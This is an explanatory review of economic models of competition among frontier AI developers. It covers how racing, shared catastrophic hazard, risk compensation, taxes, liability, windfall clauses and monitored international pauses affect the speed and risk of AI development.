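*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends the 18-month transition of the single-laboratory model to three laboratories. Each chooses how many of its chips to use for capability research. A catastrophe at one destroys them all, and a laboratory that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough hazard. Let ρ be the monthly discount rate, w the prize's share of the industry's value and κ the rate at which each month of head start improves the odds against a rival. The hazard removed must be at least

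n × ρ + κ × (n − 1) × w.

The discount rate is multiplied by n because each laboratory counts only its own share of the hazard it creates. With ρ at 0.25 percent, κ at 7.5 percent and w at one half, the minimum is 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent a month. If one rule bound all three laboratories, the minimum would be only 0.25 percent, because one of them wins the prize no matter how slowly they all go.

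| Who chooses the pace | Chips in capability research | Length of transition | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same, but each counts all the hazard it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| The same as the first row, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if this change is calculated first. If the laboratories already counted all the hazard they create, removing the contest would close only the remaining 39 percent. With a full-speed risk of 25 percent instead of 75, the two figures are 69 and 20 percent.

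Gan also chose κ to make the laboratories race at the assumed speed, so the model doesn't measure how much real companies care about the prize. The common rule maximises the laboratories' joint profits, which leaves out customers and people who would die waiting for new medicines. If the common rule could delay AI by at most a year, the risk would fall only to 47 percent.

In Gan's model, every new laboratory brings its own chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead examines a case in which firms split a fixed pool of resources as they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms share the pool, they move resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago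 Harris (2026) that firms do this because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

### How a rival reduces the value of waiting

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that such a race can make waiting worthless. Two players can each launch an AI that has a probability P of causing a catastrophe. The first to launch pays a cost K and wins a prize V if the AI is safe. The other wins nothing, and a catastrophe costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

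first to launch: (1 − P) × V − P × D − K

second: −P × D.

The loss P × D is the same whether a player launches first or comes second, so it cancels out of the comparison. Launching first is better than coming second whenever V is above K/(1 − P), however bad the catastrophe would be. A player with no rival would launch only if V were above (K + P × D)/(1 − P). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where players launch even though they expect to lose by doing so. The region widens as D grows.

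The cancellation is complete only if the rival is certain to launch. Take the earlier example of an AI worth 100 if it is safe, with a 15 percent chance of causing a loss of 400 instead. Without a rival, launching now is worth 25 and waiting a year for a perfect test 80.75. Now suppose that a rival has a probability x of launching an equally dangerous AI during that year. If it does, the company loses the prize but still suffers any catastrophe, an expected loss of 60. Waiting is then worth

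(1 − x) × 80.75 − x × 60,

which is less than 25 if x is above about 40 percent. Competition can thus wipe out a large option value without making the test any worse. But if a catastrophe cost 4,000 instead of 400, waiting would remain better than launching until x reached 88 percent. A larger disaster does deter a company that thinks its rival might wait.

In Tan's suicide region, both players would do better if both waited than if both rushed. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and treats the rival's launch as the default, which rules out both players waiting.

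Competition can also make firms wait too long. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may delay entering a market to learn from a rival's experiments. Waiting for a rival's results makes sense if a failed experiment mainly hurts the firm that ran it, but not if the failure could kill everyone.

### When companies slow down without being forced to

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two profit-seeking firms could slow down together without government intervention. In their model, there is no danger until the more advanced firm passes a safety threshold. Research raises this threshold at a fraction v of the firms' top speed. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard h of their profits ending. At top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress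 lowers them at rate β.

If h is constant above the threshold, two cutoffs determine the outcome. The last column uses α = 20 percent a year, β = 10 percent and v = 1/2.

| Hazard above the threshold | Stable behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − v) × (α − β) | Racing only | Below 5% a year |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing or staying at the threshold | 5–10% a year |
| Above (1 − v) × α | Staying at the threshold, but not racing | Above 10% a year |

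Below the lower cutoff, racing earns each firm more than joint restraint, even after allowing for the danger. Above the upper cutoff, the danger is so great that a leading firm would slow down for a while even if its rival never did. Between the two cutoffs, both firms prefer joint restraint, but each will race if it expects the other to.

Stopping then depends heavily on whether firms trust each other to stop too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop but never restart. If each thinks the other is too likely never to stop, both race until disaster strikes, even if both would rather stop together. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too.

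Secrecy also makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can hide a new model, it can build a lead before its rival responds. In the example above, with a discount rate of 15 percent a year and a hazard of 5.5 percent, joint restraint is stable if firms can hide their progress for no more than about a year. At a hazard of 5.1 percent, the limit is about two and a half months. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR track models inside the companies. Openness helps in this model but not in Armstrong and colleagues' because firms here can respond to what they see instead of choosing their safety level only once.

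The weak point in Fudenberg and Koh's model is the assumption that both firms know the exact threshold where danger begins. Nobody yet knows how to establish that threshold for a highly capable AI.

### Safer methods can lead to faster development

If safety research makes AI less dangerous, developers have less reason to go slowly and may speed up, which economists call risk compensation. In Gan's race model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if the laboratories kept their old pace. Instead, they raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their chips, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. The extra capability research cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk, and up to a third when safety productivity improves more.

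Requiring more safety work has a similar effect. In the single-laboratory model, raising safety research from 5 to 25 percent of chips lowers the risk to 46 percent. When three racing laboratories must do the same, they move all their remaining chips from serving customers to capability research, and the risk is 54 percent. Laboratories under a common rule also go somewhat faster when safety research improves, so the effect can occur without competition.

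Safety research still does more good than harm in these cases. The effect of cheaper computing power is less clear. In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety, and each 1 percent improvement in performance makes the AI θ percent less safe. If performance and safety each rise with the square root of the compute used for them, doubling the compute for both multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by 2^((1−θ)/2). The odds rise by 19 percent if θ is 0.5 and fall by 16 percent if it is 1.5.

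*Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a related model of safety and performance and also warns that technical safety research alone may not be enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, faster safety progress makes joint restraint easier, because firms that stay at the threshold give up less growth. Safety research may therefore slow a race if everyone can see where the danger starts, but speed it up if the danger rises gradually.

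### Taxes, subsidies and liability

Jones suggested paying for safety research with a tax on chips. Under the square-root assumption, Jensen and colleagues' result implies that making compute more expensive would make AI safer if θ is above 1, even before the government spent the tax money. If θ is below 1, developers cut back on safety work as well as performance, and the tax makes AI more dangerous. Nobody has measured θ for the most capable systems. A tax on capability research alone would avoid this problem, but auditors would have to distinguish capability research from safety research.

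Subsidies can also raise the risk. A small compute subsidy for one developer may bring it level with a rival and lead both to spend less on safety. A subsidy so large that no rival can compete lets the developer spend freely on safety, and the modelled risk approaches zero. Helping a developer that is much more concerned about safety than its rivals usually lowers the risk, but helping one that is only slightly more concerned often raises it. These results apply to subsidised compute, which a developer can use for safety or capabilities. A grant that pays only for safety research is less likely to raise the risk, though risk compensation would still reduce its benefit.

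Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so they can afford both safety and progress. UChicago Harris also reports that a public AI project that put safety before speed could make private firms more cautious.

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it imposes on others. It can't work in the usual way for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Tan therefore proposes that developers post a deposit and lose it if they launch without independent safety certification. Tan calculates that the deposit must be 2 × D, where D is the catastrophe's cost to each of the two players, and concedes that nobody could pay so much. But that formula assumes developers lose the deposit only if the AI proves dangerous, which has probability P. If they lost it after any uncertified launch, as Tan's proposal says, 2 × P × D would be enough, which is 0.3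 × D when P is 15 percent. Even that could be far beyond a company's means, and it leaves out the losses of everyone except the two players.

Ordinary accidents may need less intervention. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should already lead companies to invest in preventing many of them, while research on catastrophic risks remains neglected.

Another remedy is to make winning less important. A windfall clause would oblige the winner to share AI's profits. For Tan's two players, the loser's share must be at least

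P × D/(K + 2 × P × D),

which is close to half when the expected catastrophe is much costlier than building the AI. Gan's numbers suggest that a partial remedy would still help. If a head start were half as decisive, the risk would fall from 75 to 49 percent.

### Limits that bind every company

In Gan's model of a race among three laboratories, one laboratory acting carefully on its own does little to reduce the risk. If it cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of its chips, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, and that drop is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about credible commitments because, in their model, rivals respond to one firm's commitment by slowing down.

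Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of development or set penalties. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, though the audits could lower the risk by improving safety work.

Gan finds that complete openness could replace a common speed limit, but every laboratory would have to publish all its capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would share fully in the hazard its research created, so they would slow to the same pace as under the limit. Foreign rivals would also be able to read the findings.

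### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

A country that limits AI development at home is still exposed to development in other countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader, so it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Some domestic rules lower the leader's own risk but raise the world's, because they slow the leader late in the transition, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous stage.

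If both countries pause, each gains from the lower risk but is tempted to continue in secret. Cooperation is possible if monitoring costs neither country more than it gains from the pause. Racing is also stable, so the countries might never reach an agreement that would benefit both.

Computing power keeps growing during the pause, which gives a secret programme more chips. The time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. The other country then has less time to respond, so deterring a breach requires more monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring costs too much once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months.

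| Terms of the agreement | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Main case | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also carry out matching, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |

The AI Futures Project's Plan A calls for the United States and China to pause for five years from 2035, nearly twice as long as the best case in the table. The table's exact figures depend on assumed national gains and monitoring costs. The main case also assumes a fixed 12-month period in which a secret advance would benefit the leader, and the agreement could fail sooner if that period shrank too.

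Growing computing power shortens the response time, so a pause that also limited new chips should last longer. An agreement is also easier to keep when one country is well ahead in computing power. If the follower had as many chips as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring a secret advance would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.
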